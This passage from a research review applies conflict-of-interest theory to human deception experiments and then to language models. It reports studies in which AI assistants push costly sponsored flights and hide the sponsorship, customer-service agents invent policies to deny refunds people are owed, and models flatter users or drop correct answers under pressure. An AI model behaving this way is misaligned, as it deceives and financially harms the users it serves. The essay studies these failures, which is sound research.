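| Gneezy, small stakes | +$1 | −$1 | −1.0 | 36% |
| Gneezy, large loss | +$1 | −$10 | −0.2 | 17% |
| Gneezy, large stakes | +$10 | −$10 | −1.0 | 52% |
| Erat and Gneezy, selfish | +$1 | −$5 | −0.4 | Just over a third |
| Erat and Gneezy, altruistic | −$1 | +$10 | −0.2 | About a third |
| Erat and Gneezy, Pareto | +$10 | +$10 | +1.0 | 65% |

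The most common lie in the table involves no conflict of interest, so Wagner and Arkin's rule, which requires correspondence below −0.33, would return "false" for it. The altruistic lie has the same correspondence as Gneezy's version with the large loss, but about twice as many people told it, even though it cost them money.

The 35 percent who told the truth in the Pareto version seem to have given up $10 for both players rather than lie. Erat and Gneezy took this as evidence of a pure aversion to lying. *Who never tells a lie?*, by Vanberg, repeated the experiment with 106 senders and asked what they expected the receiver to do. Of the 32 senders (30 percent) who told the truth, 24 expected the receiver to pick a different number from the one in the message. If they were right, telling the truth was more profitable than lying. Vanberg estimates that between 6 and 16 percent of people showed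 a pure aversion to lying. In a 2009 version of Gneezy's game, Sutter also found that some senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. An experiment that counts only false messages would miss this kind of deception.

Vanberg then designed a game in which senders could be more confident that receivers would follow them. The 36 participants played in fixed pairs, and both members knew they would always earn the same amount as each other. In some rounds a right guess by the receiver paid each player €12 and a wrong guess €6, and in others it was the reverse. Only the sender knew which. Every sender told the truth in the 72 rounds where a right guess paid more and lied in the 72 where a wrong guess paid more.

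Correspondence was +1 in all 144 rounds, so it could not have predicted any of this. The rounds differed in whether a true or a false belief would lead the listener to the better result. Wagner and Arkin's rule does not include this difference, because it is based on the assumption that the truth serves the listener better.

Vanberg's result is unusually clear, but the wider evidence is mixed. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2021) lists 13 studies of lies that benefit both sides. Ten found some reluctance to tell such lies, and only five of the nine that compared them with selfish lies found people less reluctant to tell them. In some of the studies, people lied to the experimenter, who might count as a victim.

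Cartwright and her colleagues' own experiment comes closer to flattery. One student guessed ten coin tosses, and another tossed the coin and marked the guesses. Honest markers should report about five correct guesses on average. In China, markers who earned money for each correct guess reported 6.1. Markers who earned money for each wrong guess still reported 5.9, so they seem to have inflated the other student's score at their own expense. That group had 38 markers, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In Britain the averages were 5.8 and about 5.4, and the lower one could be luck. Reversing the marker's financial interest made little difference in either country.

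### More truth than theory predicts

Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model predicts how much information a biased adviser can convey at each level of conflict. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested it on students in Los Angeles. A computer showed the sender a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent the receiver a message about it, and the receiver chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed gap. Both players knew the gap, and no two people played each other more than once.

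The table shows two correlations for each gap. The first, between the secret number and the message, measures how truthful senders were. The second, between the secret number and the receiver's choice, measures how much of the information reached the decision.

| Gap | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, found | Number and choice, predicted | Number and choice, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
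| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Truthfulness fell as the conflict grew, as the model predicts. But at every gap except the smallest, senders were more truthful than the model allows. At a gap of 4, messages still had some value, though the model predicts they would have none. Senders did not become less truthful with practice, even in a session of 31 rounds.

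Receivers also trusted messages too much. At the largest gap, their choices correlated at 0.54 with messages they should have ignored. Senders were more honest than the model predicts, but they still exaggerated enough that receivers did worse by trusting them. Receivers earned 65.8 points on average, compared with the 71.6 they could have expected from always picking 5. Senders earned 36.9 points, about 7 more than the model predicts.

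Restricting people to numbers might have caused some of this, since a number is more precise than the vague categories the model predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, therefore let some senders write whatever they liked. Their 74 participants played a similar game with targets from −100 to 100, where the sender wanted the receiver to overshoot by 40 or 80. The correlation between the target and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers. With free text, which is also how assistants communicate, receivers' choices were still about 17 points closer to the target when the conflict was smaller, compared with about 13 points with numbers. Free text raised players' earnings by about 50 cents a round on average, but most of the gain went to senders under the larger conflict.

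The extra truth-telling may be strategic rather than the result of a preference for honesty. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) found in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking* that the vast majority of truthful messages were the sender's best choice given what the sender believed about the receiver. A person who tells the truth for this reason may stop when those beliefs change.

### Trust and cooperation in daily life

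Laboratory games leave out most of what interdependence theory is about, such as friendships and future dealings. Two large studies looked at ordinary life by sending people short surveys on their phones. They measured trust and cooperation, which are related to lying but not the same, since people trust liars they haven't caught and a white lie may even be a form of cooperation.

In *Trust in Everyday Life*, Weiss, Michels and colleagues (2020) surveyed 427 people in Germany five times a day for five days. Whenever participants had recently talked to someone, they rated how much they trusted that person and answered one question on each of the five dimensions in Gerpott and colleagues' questionnaire. The main analysis covers 4,709 interactions.

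Trust was slightly lower when people perceived more conflict of interest (standardised effect −0.10) and slightly higher when they knew what the other person wanted (+0.08). An effect of −0.10 means that trust was a tenth of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in perceived conflict. Closeness to the other person (0.24) and the other person's perceived morality (0.15) had larger effects. Trust was also lower when power was unequal, whichever side had more of it, but that effect was only about −0.01. Mutual dependence and future interdependence had no reliable effect on average.

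Those averages don't show how the dimensions interact. When conflict was low, people trusted the other person more if their present behaviour would affect later dealings, but when conflict was high, they trusted the other person less if it would. Information certainty and equal power also mattered more when conflict was high. The dimensions may therefore predict trust better in combination than one at a time, though Weiss and colleagues explored these combinations without predicting their effects beforehand.

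The identity of the other person accounted for 63 percent of the variation in trust, so a description of the situation that leaves it out will miss much of that variation. Stable differences between participants accounted for 16 percent, and other changes between interactions accounted for the remaining 21 percent.

In *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020) collected 6,766 reports from 139 romantic couples and 7,248 from another 284 people, each over one week. People cooperated more when they depended more on each other and less when their interests conflicted. Relative power was not directly associated with cooperation, but cooperation dropped more with conflict among people who had more power or were more mutually dependent. The associations for dependence and conflict also appeared in laboratory experiments. Most everyday situations involved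 moderate dependence, equal power and compatible interests, unlike the sharp conflicts that economists often study.

In both studies the same person usually rated the situation and the outcome, and someone who feels distrustful may also see more conflict. Columbus and colleagues could partly check for this because both members of a couple sometimes described the same event. The partners largely agreed about how dependent they were, whether their interests conflicted and how much they had cooperated. This suggests the ratings reflect something real about the situation, at least between people who know each other well.

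### From people to language models

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, which includes sales talk and polite white lies. A model may well write more like a salesperson when its instructions describe a commission, and more like a kind friend when a nervous writer shares a first novel. A reasonable starting guess is therefore that the effects in models run in the same direction as those in people. White lies seem particularly likely to carry over, since people tell them without any financial motive.

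The sizes of these effects may not carry over to models. Gneezy's senders could keep their $10, but a model that reads about a $10 gain receives nothing. If it lies more often when the figure is larger, it is responding to a description of an incentive. Models also may not share people's reluctance to lie, because later training can strengthen or weaken any reluctance they learned from human text.

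A rate of lying also means something different for a model. In Gneezy's experiment, each sender made one choice, and 36 percent of them lied. A model that lies in 36 percent of conversations is a single system whose behavior varies between conversations, perhaps because of small changes in wording. The distinction between people who never lie and people who lie whenever it suits them might also exist between models, or it might not.

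Giving models these same games also poses a practical problem, because the experiments are famous and descriptions of them are probably in the training data. A model that reproduces Gneezy's percentages may be repeating a published result, so new scenarios make better tests.

The findings about receivers apply more directly to AI assistants than the findings about senders, because the users of assistants are people. If Cai and Wang's receivers were too trusting even when they knew the sender's exact bias, users who don't know about a commission probably will be too, although people may not trust a machine the way they trust a fellow student.

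## Experiments that set a company's interest against the user's

The most direct test of the prediction about conflict is to make a model choose between a customer's financial interest and a company's. Wu and colleagues did this with flight bookings. In their main experiment, a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had two similar flights to choose from. One cost $500 to $699. The other cost $1,200 to $1,500 and was on one of three airlines that the model's standing instructions named as sponsors. The researchers drew the airlines at random in each trial, so a general preference for one airline could not explain the results.

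The experiment covered 23 models from seven families. Some customers had well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeon, and others had poorly paid ones, such as warehouse worker. Most models answered both with and without writing out their reasoning first. Each combination of model, customer type and answering method had 100 trials.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. At the midpoints of the two price ranges, the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other $600, which makes it more than twice as expensive, rather than "nearly twice" as Wu and colleagues describe it.

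The models recommended the sponsored flight in 64 percent of trials with well-paid customers and 49 percent of trials with poorly paid ones. Written reasoning widened this gap, mostly by raising the rate for well-paid customers. Losing $750 hurts a warehouse worker more than a neurosurgeon, so the pattern resembles that of Gneezy's senders, who lied less when the receiver had more to lose. But a model could also produce this pattern just by associating surgeons with expensive tickets.

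The experiment had no trials without a sponsor, so nobody has measured how much of the 83 or 28 percent is due to the sponsorship. A model with no reason to favour either airline would presumably pick the cheaper flight nearly every time, since the flights hardly differ in anything but price.

### Does a larger commission matter?

If conflict of interest drives these recommendations, a 20 percent commission should distort them more than a 1 percent commission. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling the models what commission the site would earn (1, 10 or 20 percent of the ticket price) and how much money the customer had (from $400 to $200,000). They then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

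log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (change in the customer's outcome) + γ × (commission in dollars)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it recommends the cheaper one. The change in the customer's outcome is the negative of the price difference, as a share of the customer's money. α measures the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. A high β means that the model is less likely to recommend that flight when the customer would lose more, and a high γ means that it is more likely to do so when the company would earn more. The researchers divided the customer's loss and the company's gain by their respective standard deviations to put them on a common scale.

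Across the 22 models analyzed, the median β with written reasoning was 0.54 and the median γ was 0.07. At these values, a model that recommends the sponsored flight half the time would do so about 63 percent of the time if the customer's loss were one standard deviation smaller, and about 52 percent if the commission were one standard deviation larger. Three models had a negative γ, so they recommended the sponsored flight slightly less often when the commission was higher. Some models had little room to react because they already recommended the sponsored flight almost every time.

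The formula also explains little of what most models did. On a standard measure of fit, where 0 means no better than assuming a constant rate, the formula scored below 0.14 for 20 of the 22 models.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with 100 trials for each combination. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

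| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Within each column, the rate varies with the commission by six points at most and in no consistent direction. It rises by nearly 80 points with the customer's money, but most of that increase comes between $500 and $5,000. A customer with $500 can't pay for the sponsored flight, so recommending it would earn the company nothing either. That part of the increase is therefore no evidence that the model gives weight to the customer's welfare. The further rise of about 20 points, among customers who can afford either flight, is better evidence that it does.

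Maier and colleagues also report that their α for this model, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The original appears to be a probability, since Claude 4.5 Opus, which never recommended the sponsored flight in this test, has an α of 0. The 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69 percent, so the match is less close than it looks. Maier and colleagues do replicate the weak effect of the commission.

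The index of correspondence, by contrast, changes greatly with the commission. For a customer who buys whatever the assistant recommends, at the midpoint prices, it is about −0.04 with a 1 percent commission, −0.35 with 10 percent and −0.64 with 20 percent. Wagner and Arkin's rule requires a value below −0.33, so the index crosses their threshold between 1 and 10 percent, while the models' behaviour hardly changes. These results do not support the prediction that more conflict brings more misleading advice. At best they support a cruder prediction, that models favour a sponsor once they know there is one.

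Unlike Gneezy's senders, the models could not keep the money, and their instruction to favour the sponsors was worded the same at every commission level. Their responses may have depended largely on that instruction and little on the size of the commission.

### What the assistants left out

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the assistant to book it. Every model still brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge how the assistants presented the sponsored flight.

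The judge found no false prices, durations or stopovers. When the assistants mentioned the sponsored flight, they hid its price in 21 percent of cases on average, mostly because of weaker models, and failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent. Some also praised the sponsored flight more than the one the customer had asked for. Because the researchers assigned sponsors at random, an impartial assistant should favor the sponsored flight this way at most half the time, and less often if it considers price. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95 percent of cases.

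This fits the prediction about information asymmetry, because customers see the price before paying but have little way to learn about the site's deal with an airline.

However, a model may leave out the sponsorship without trying to sell the flight. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it in at least 95 percent of cases, yet almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one. That looks more like a habit of not discussing its instructions than an attempt to sell. The omission may mislead the customer either way, but deception in the sense used here also requires that it serve some end. An experiment could check for such a habit by testing whether the same model also leaves out business arrangements that have no bearing on the sale.

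The 65 percent figure also depends on the judge. Maier and colleagues had three models score the same 1,000 replies from a rerun of this experiment. Two OpenAI judges marked the sponsorship as hidden in about a third of the replies, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, did so in only 5 percent. (These shares are lower than 65 percent partly because they include replies that never mentioned the sponsored flight.) In an early version of their pipeline, the judge was also given the assistant's private reasoning, and it counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer because the word "sponsoring" appeared there. The judges agreed much more closely on whether the assistant had mentioned the sponsored flight.

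### Denying customers what they are owed

In the flight experiments, an assistant could serve the company by praising one option and omitting a few facts. Serving the company is harder when the customer asks for something specific and is entitled to it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests this kind of conflict in eight areas of customer service, including refunds, security deposits, vehicle recalls and debt collection. The company gains by withholding something it owes in every area except debt collection, where it gains by collecting money the customer doesn't owe.

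The benchmark has 112 cases based on real laws and published company policies. In 64 of them the customer is entitled to the outcome they want, and in the other 48 the correct response is to refuse. Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score the conversation only if the model answers correctly, so a false denial is unlikely to come from the model not knowing what the customer is owed. The models with reported results passed between 89 and 100 percent of these checks in cases where the customer was entitled to the outcome.

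The model then receives one of three private notes and talks to a simulated customer. The experiment covered eighteen models, with 1,008 conversations each. A separate judge model, GPT-5.1, counted a lie only if it could quote the tested model's exact words.

| Condition | What the private note contains | Conversations with a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Honest control | A request to resolve the case accurately and according to policy | At most 2.1% for any model reported |
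| Emergent | A business reason to avoid paying, with no mention of deception | About 24–25% on average |
| Instructed | An order to deny the entitlement and give a false reason, with examples | About 69% on average |

The jump from the first row to the second is the strongest evidence in this section that a conflict of interest increases lying. The models gave the right answer when nothing was at stake, and nobody had told them to lie. The average combines models that ranged from never lying to lying in more than half of conversations.

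The control note includes a request for accuracy and the emergent note doesn't, so part of the difference in results may come from removing that request. Testing a note that mentioned neither accuracy nor costs would show how large that part is.

The initial check also covers only the entitlement, while some of the lies were about other things, such as an invented fee or deadline. In about a third of the emergent conversations with a lie, the agent told the customer at some point about the option they were owed. Counting only the conversations where it never did lowers the average for the 15 models with stored transcripts from 21.9 to 14.7 percent in the emergent condition and from 63.3 to 52.1 percent in the instructed one, but the gap between the conditions remains.

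These agents told outright lies, unlike the flight assistants. In the two deception conditions, 82 to 96 percent of the lies outside debt collection involved a made-up policy. In one example, a customer whose charging station had arrived without its power adapter asked for a refund to their card. The agent falsely replied that customers closing their accounts can receive only store credit.

The difference probably lies in what the company needs the customer to do. A travel site can earn its commission without telling the customer about it, but a shop that wants to avoid paying a refund has to give the customer who asked for it a reason to give up. The degree of conflict may be similar in both cases, so it would not by itself predict whether an assistant will lie or keep silent.

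### Trusting and suspicious customers

KnownLieBench also varied how much the simulated customer initially trusted the agent. Every customer could look up the policy. Suspicious customers often did, while trusting ones usually took the agent's word. The agent couldn't see the level of trust, but it could pick up hints from the customer's messages.

Customers' trust hardly changed how often the agents lied. The average stayed at 24 to 25 percent in the emergent condition and around 69 percent in the instructed one. But among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, the share of emergent lies that succeeded rose from about 18 percent with suspicious customers to 58 percent with trusting ones, and the share that customers detected fell from 72 to 32 percent. In most areas, a lie counted as successful if the customer didn't detect it and didn't get what they were owed.

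These 11 models lied in about 38 percent of emergent conversations, whether the customer was suspicious or trusting. At that rate, roughly 7 in every 100 conversations with a suspicious customer ended with a successful lie, compared with about 22 in every 100 with a trusting one.

Lies worked better on trusting customers partly because the researchers had instructed those customers to accept any explanation that sounded reasonable. It is more informative that the agents did not lie less to customers who were likely to catch them, even though most of their lies to suspicious customers failed. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, an adviser adjusts its message to how sceptical the listener is. However, the agents' instructions never mentioned that customers could look up the policy, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if it knew that.

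### Models in economists' games

Customer-service cases are realistic, but the amount of conflict in each is hard to measure exactly. Laboratory games let researchers set it precisely. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it, and the researchers varied its bias towards larger numbers from 0 to 0.12.

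The table shows how much of the information the messages conveyed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the number to within a twentieth of the range). The average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which often didn't follow the required format. The middle column shows the theoretical maximum when both sides understand each other's motives.

| Bias | Most informative outcome in theory | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|
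| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less information as the conflict of interest grew, as did the students in Cai and Wang's experiment. Like the students, the models revealed more than the theory predicts, by a wide margin.

However, their typical message was the true number plus the bias. In the storage example, a user who needed 500 gigabytes would hear "540" at a bias of 0.04. Users could subtract a fixed exaggeration like this if they knew about it.

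Asking the model to be honest made little difference. Some prompts told it to maximise its payoff, some stressed accurate and honest communication, and some did neither. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports from all three kinds of prompt were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias, so the honesty prompt can't have removed the exaggeration at that bias. It is debatable whether these messages were lies, because most were just a number, which could be a false report of what the model saw or an open request for the listener to choose that number.

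The exaggeration increased with the size of the conflict, whereas the flight recommendations barely changed with the commission. The tasks differ in how easily a model can turn its incentive into an answer. In the game, the prompt gives the adviser's ideal outcome on the same scale as the message, and the model only has to add two numbers. The flight assistant has to decide whether an extra $100 for the site justifies a worse choice for the customer. Models' answers may therefore vary with the size of the conflict mainly when the prompt states the incentive as a target.

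Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the game can't show whether models would choose to be vague when vagueness benefits them. The simulated listener worked out the true number from the pattern of messages, so a vague adviser would have earned less than a clear one. Gemini 3.5 Flash does seem able to be vague in the way the theory predicts. When told how many categories to expect, it stated a correct category in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, but no model used such categories without a hint.

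*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep promises in group games. The researchers gave each of nine models a public announcement of what it would do, then let it choose in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with only two options, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to gain by departing from it. However, the researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make these promises.

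### Are the models just obeying?

Instruction-following could explain most of this without any theory of interdependence. An operator told its assistant to favour certain airlines, and the assistant did. On this view, the commission made no difference because the order stayed the same, and an order to favour the sponsors without any reason would have worked equally well.

Wu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and kept their instructions mild. One version asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, another asked it to try to guide customers towards buying them, and a third described favouring them as a company guideline. None required the model to recommend a sponsored flight every time. The rates did not differ detectably between the first version and either of the others (p = 0.90 and p = 0.66), so the results probably don't depend on the wording of one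 instruction. The objection remains, because Wu and colleagues told the model which airlines to favour in all three versions.

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from Maier and colleagues. They tested ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models on the flight task, then added a one-sentence instruction of at most thirty tokens (roughly 20 words) to the customer's message.

| Customer's addition | Sponsored picks, ten open-weight models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
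|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective sentence combines the table with a request to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that request works almost as well on its own. The models mostly needed a clear statement of what the customer wanted, although the paper's title attributes the effect to the table.

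The rate fell from about half to almost nothing even though the customer's loss and the company's gain were the same in every row, so the outcome matrix alone can't explain the drop. The exact rates are uncertain, since estimates of the open-weight baseline from three judge models ranged from 47 to 71 percent, but the last sentence brought the rate below 2 percent with all three. The result also fits the prediction that giving users more power reduces self-serving advice, although a customer has to suspect something before thinking of such a request.

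Obedience doesn't fully explain these results. In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the sponsorship instruction and added that the model should act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped. In the replication, GPT-4o's rate fell from 45 to 26 percent, while the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini rose, often to above 90 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended the sponsored flight much less often even when told to act only for the company. Because the sponsorship and customer-interest instructions contradict each other, it isn't obvious what perfect obedience would look like, but it shouldn't produce these results.

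The payday loan experiment is harder to explain as simple obedience. The customer needed money for something like rent or a brother's insulin. The standing instructions named two lenders as sponsors and told the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model that considered the loans harmful could have obeyed by leaving them out. Wu and colleagues tested ten models. Claude 4.5 Opus left the loans out almost every time, while the other nine recommended them in at least 60 percent of trials. Some may have judged that an expensive loan is better than no insulin, but that would be poor judgement about the customer's interests rather than simple obedience.

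Maier and colleagues found even higher rates, with 958 promotions in 1,000 trials for the open-weight models and 200 in 200 for the OpenAI models. They counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including warnings, though a check of 30 replies suggested that few were warnings. They treat this as the exception that customers can't fix, arguing that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers. They didn't test that claim, because they tried the added sentences only on flights. Asking for a table of what each way of borrowing costs might help here too.

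In KnownLieBench, the order and the lie are easier to separate. The emergent note in the refund cases told the agent to avoid paying in cash "by any means available to you in the conversation". This order specifies an outcome, and an agent could follow it honestly by explaining the advantages of store credit and hoping the customer agrees. The agents that lied chose that method themselves. But an agent could also read "by any means" as permission to lie, and running the same cases without those words would show how much they affect lying.

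Some models also lied far more often when ordered to than when they had only a business reason to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in about 87 percent of conversations under orders and in 9 to 16 percent with only the business reason. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were about 37 percent and under 2 percent. A model's willingness to deceive when ordered to is therefore a poor guide to whether it will deceive when it has only a motive.

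The sceptic is probably right that these models respond more to their instructions than to how much money is at stake. Conflict of interest still matters because it affects which instructions a company writes. A site that earns nothing from an airline has no reason to tell its assistant to favour that airline. The outcome matrix may therefore predict the operator's behaviour better than the model's, and someone who could read the operator's instructions might gain little from the matrix.

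A fairly simple experiment could test whether a booking site's assistant favours an airline because it is asked to or because the site profits from bookings. One group of assistants would be told that the site earns a commission from the airline, but not asked to favour it. A second group would be asked to favour the airline, with no mention of money. A third would be told that the airline pays the site a flat fee whether or not anyone books. If only the request changes the recommendations, the assistants are following instructions. If the commission changes them without a request and the flat fee does not, the assistants are responding to the conflict of interest.

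## Experiments on sycophancy, where interests seem to match

An assistant that pushes an expensive flight serves a company at the traveller's expense. Sycophancy is harder to explain as a conflict of interest, because nobody in the conversation seems to want the user misled. When a writer asks whether a story is good and the assistant calls it brilliant, the praise seems to serve both of them.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes flattery between people as behaviour that serves the flatterer, often aimed at someone more powerful, such as a manager. It notes that an AI system has no self-interest in the usual sense. The theory can still cover sycophancy if the assistant's outcome is the user's approval, as in the earlier business-plan example. That outcome matches what the user wants now but conflicts with what they need later. This explanation requires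 that users like sycophantic replies and are worse off for them, and that models respond to the difference between what users like and what is good for them.

Much of the research follows *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. The assistants often dropped correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". Human raters, and models trained to predict human ratings, tended to favour replies that agreed with the user. Newer experiments vary the conversation to see when assistants are sycophantic.

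### Giving way on facts

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 200 questions with their reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer or opinion for three more turns. The table shows how often models that did not agree with the user at the start agreed at the end.

| What the user pushed | Conversations where the model adopted it |
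|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle, refuted only by several clues together | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The user pushes equally hard in every row, so a constant tendency to seek approval can't explain a range from 1 to 77 percent. The puzzles differ in how hard the claim is for the assistant to check. That difficulty is only loosely related to information asymmetry, because the assistant often doesn't have the answer to the hard puzzles either.

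Yang and colleagues separated these cases by checking how each model answered the same puzzle in other conversations, before the user applied any pressure. Models gave way in 3.5 percent of conversations about hard puzzles they nearly always solved, and in 35.5 percent of conversations about hard puzzles they nearly always got wrong. The researchers retested two of the models with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle or equation. Most of this caving therefore looks more like error than flattery, with models that lacked an answer following a user who sounded sure of one.

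Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, found that models abandoned correct answers much more often. GPT 5.4 mini abandoned 21 to 23 percent of its correct answers on two multiple-choice tests, and 39 to 48 percent when the user flatly called the answer incorrect. But they counted a model as knowing the answer if it had picked the right option once, which it could do by guessing. Yang and colleagues required it to be right at least 80 percent of the time, so their test gives a better idea of how often models give up answers they know.

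The last row of the table differs because it covers personal choices about mental health and wellbeing, which have no correct answer to look up. In 303 conversations a model offered the user crisis resources, and in 53 of those it also endorsed the choice. In these 53 cases the models seem to have detected a possible danger and approved anyway, as the rescue predicts. Some endorsements may only have meant that the decision was the user's to make. Human raters hesitated over two replies that amounted to "it is your call, go ahead".

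### Protecting the user's self-image

Personal advice gives an assistant more room to flatter than a factual question does. Cheng, Yu and colleagues, who built a test called ELEPHANT, define "social sycophancy" as excessive protection of the user's face, the positive self-image people try to maintain in conversation. They took posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models affirmed behaviour the forum had condemned in 42 percent of cases.

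A forum's verdict can be wrong, so a model that sides with the poster may just disagree with the crowd. Comparing models with individual people is more useful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

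Newer models do this too. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages. In one example, a team lead wants to hear that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The share of conversations with a sycophantic reply ranged from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was giving up a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence, and 94 percent of failures came after the first reply. The scenarios were built to be difficult, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, but they are far above the 1.3 percent for simple facts.

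### Whose opinion it is

Keeping a claim the same while changing who holds it tests the role of approval more cleanly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open-weight models multiple-choice exam questions preceded by a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7 percent of the time.

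Wang and colleagues then compared opinions from a user who claimed some expertise with the same opinions attributed to a third person of equal expertise. All seven models agreed more with the first-person version, by 13.6 percent on average. The user loses nothing when a model contradicts a third person, so the third-person version removes most of the conflict between being accurate and pleasing the user. The result therefore fits the prediction about conflict, though the models still often agreed with the third person.

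Users' claimed expertise made almost no difference to how often models agreed with them. Users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, and no model's agreement rate changed by more than 4.4 percent. The theory predicts that models should mislead experts less, because experts can more easily spot a false answer. A model that treats opinions as evidence should instead agree with experts more, but neither effect appeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models did not encode the difference in expertise, because their internal representations of the three kinds of user largely overlapped. More capable models may well encode it.

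### Remembering the user

Many assistants now keep a memory of past conversations. If assistants flatter users more when another conversation is likely, they should flatter remembered users more than strangers.

Jain and colleagues had 38 US students use a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile based on it. The last two columns show the change from the first, in percentage points.

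| Model | Sycophantic without context | With the conversation history | With the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was drawn from. The profile came with a request to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this request mattered more than the information in the profile. Some of the effect was also unrelated to the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points, after long conversations that the students had not taken part in.

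Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated some of these causes. They wrote roughly 3,300 messages from invented users and measured how often 14 models agreed with claims they should have corrected or qualified. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of a different user had little effect. A long run of unrelated maths, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the length of the conversation alone isn't the cause.

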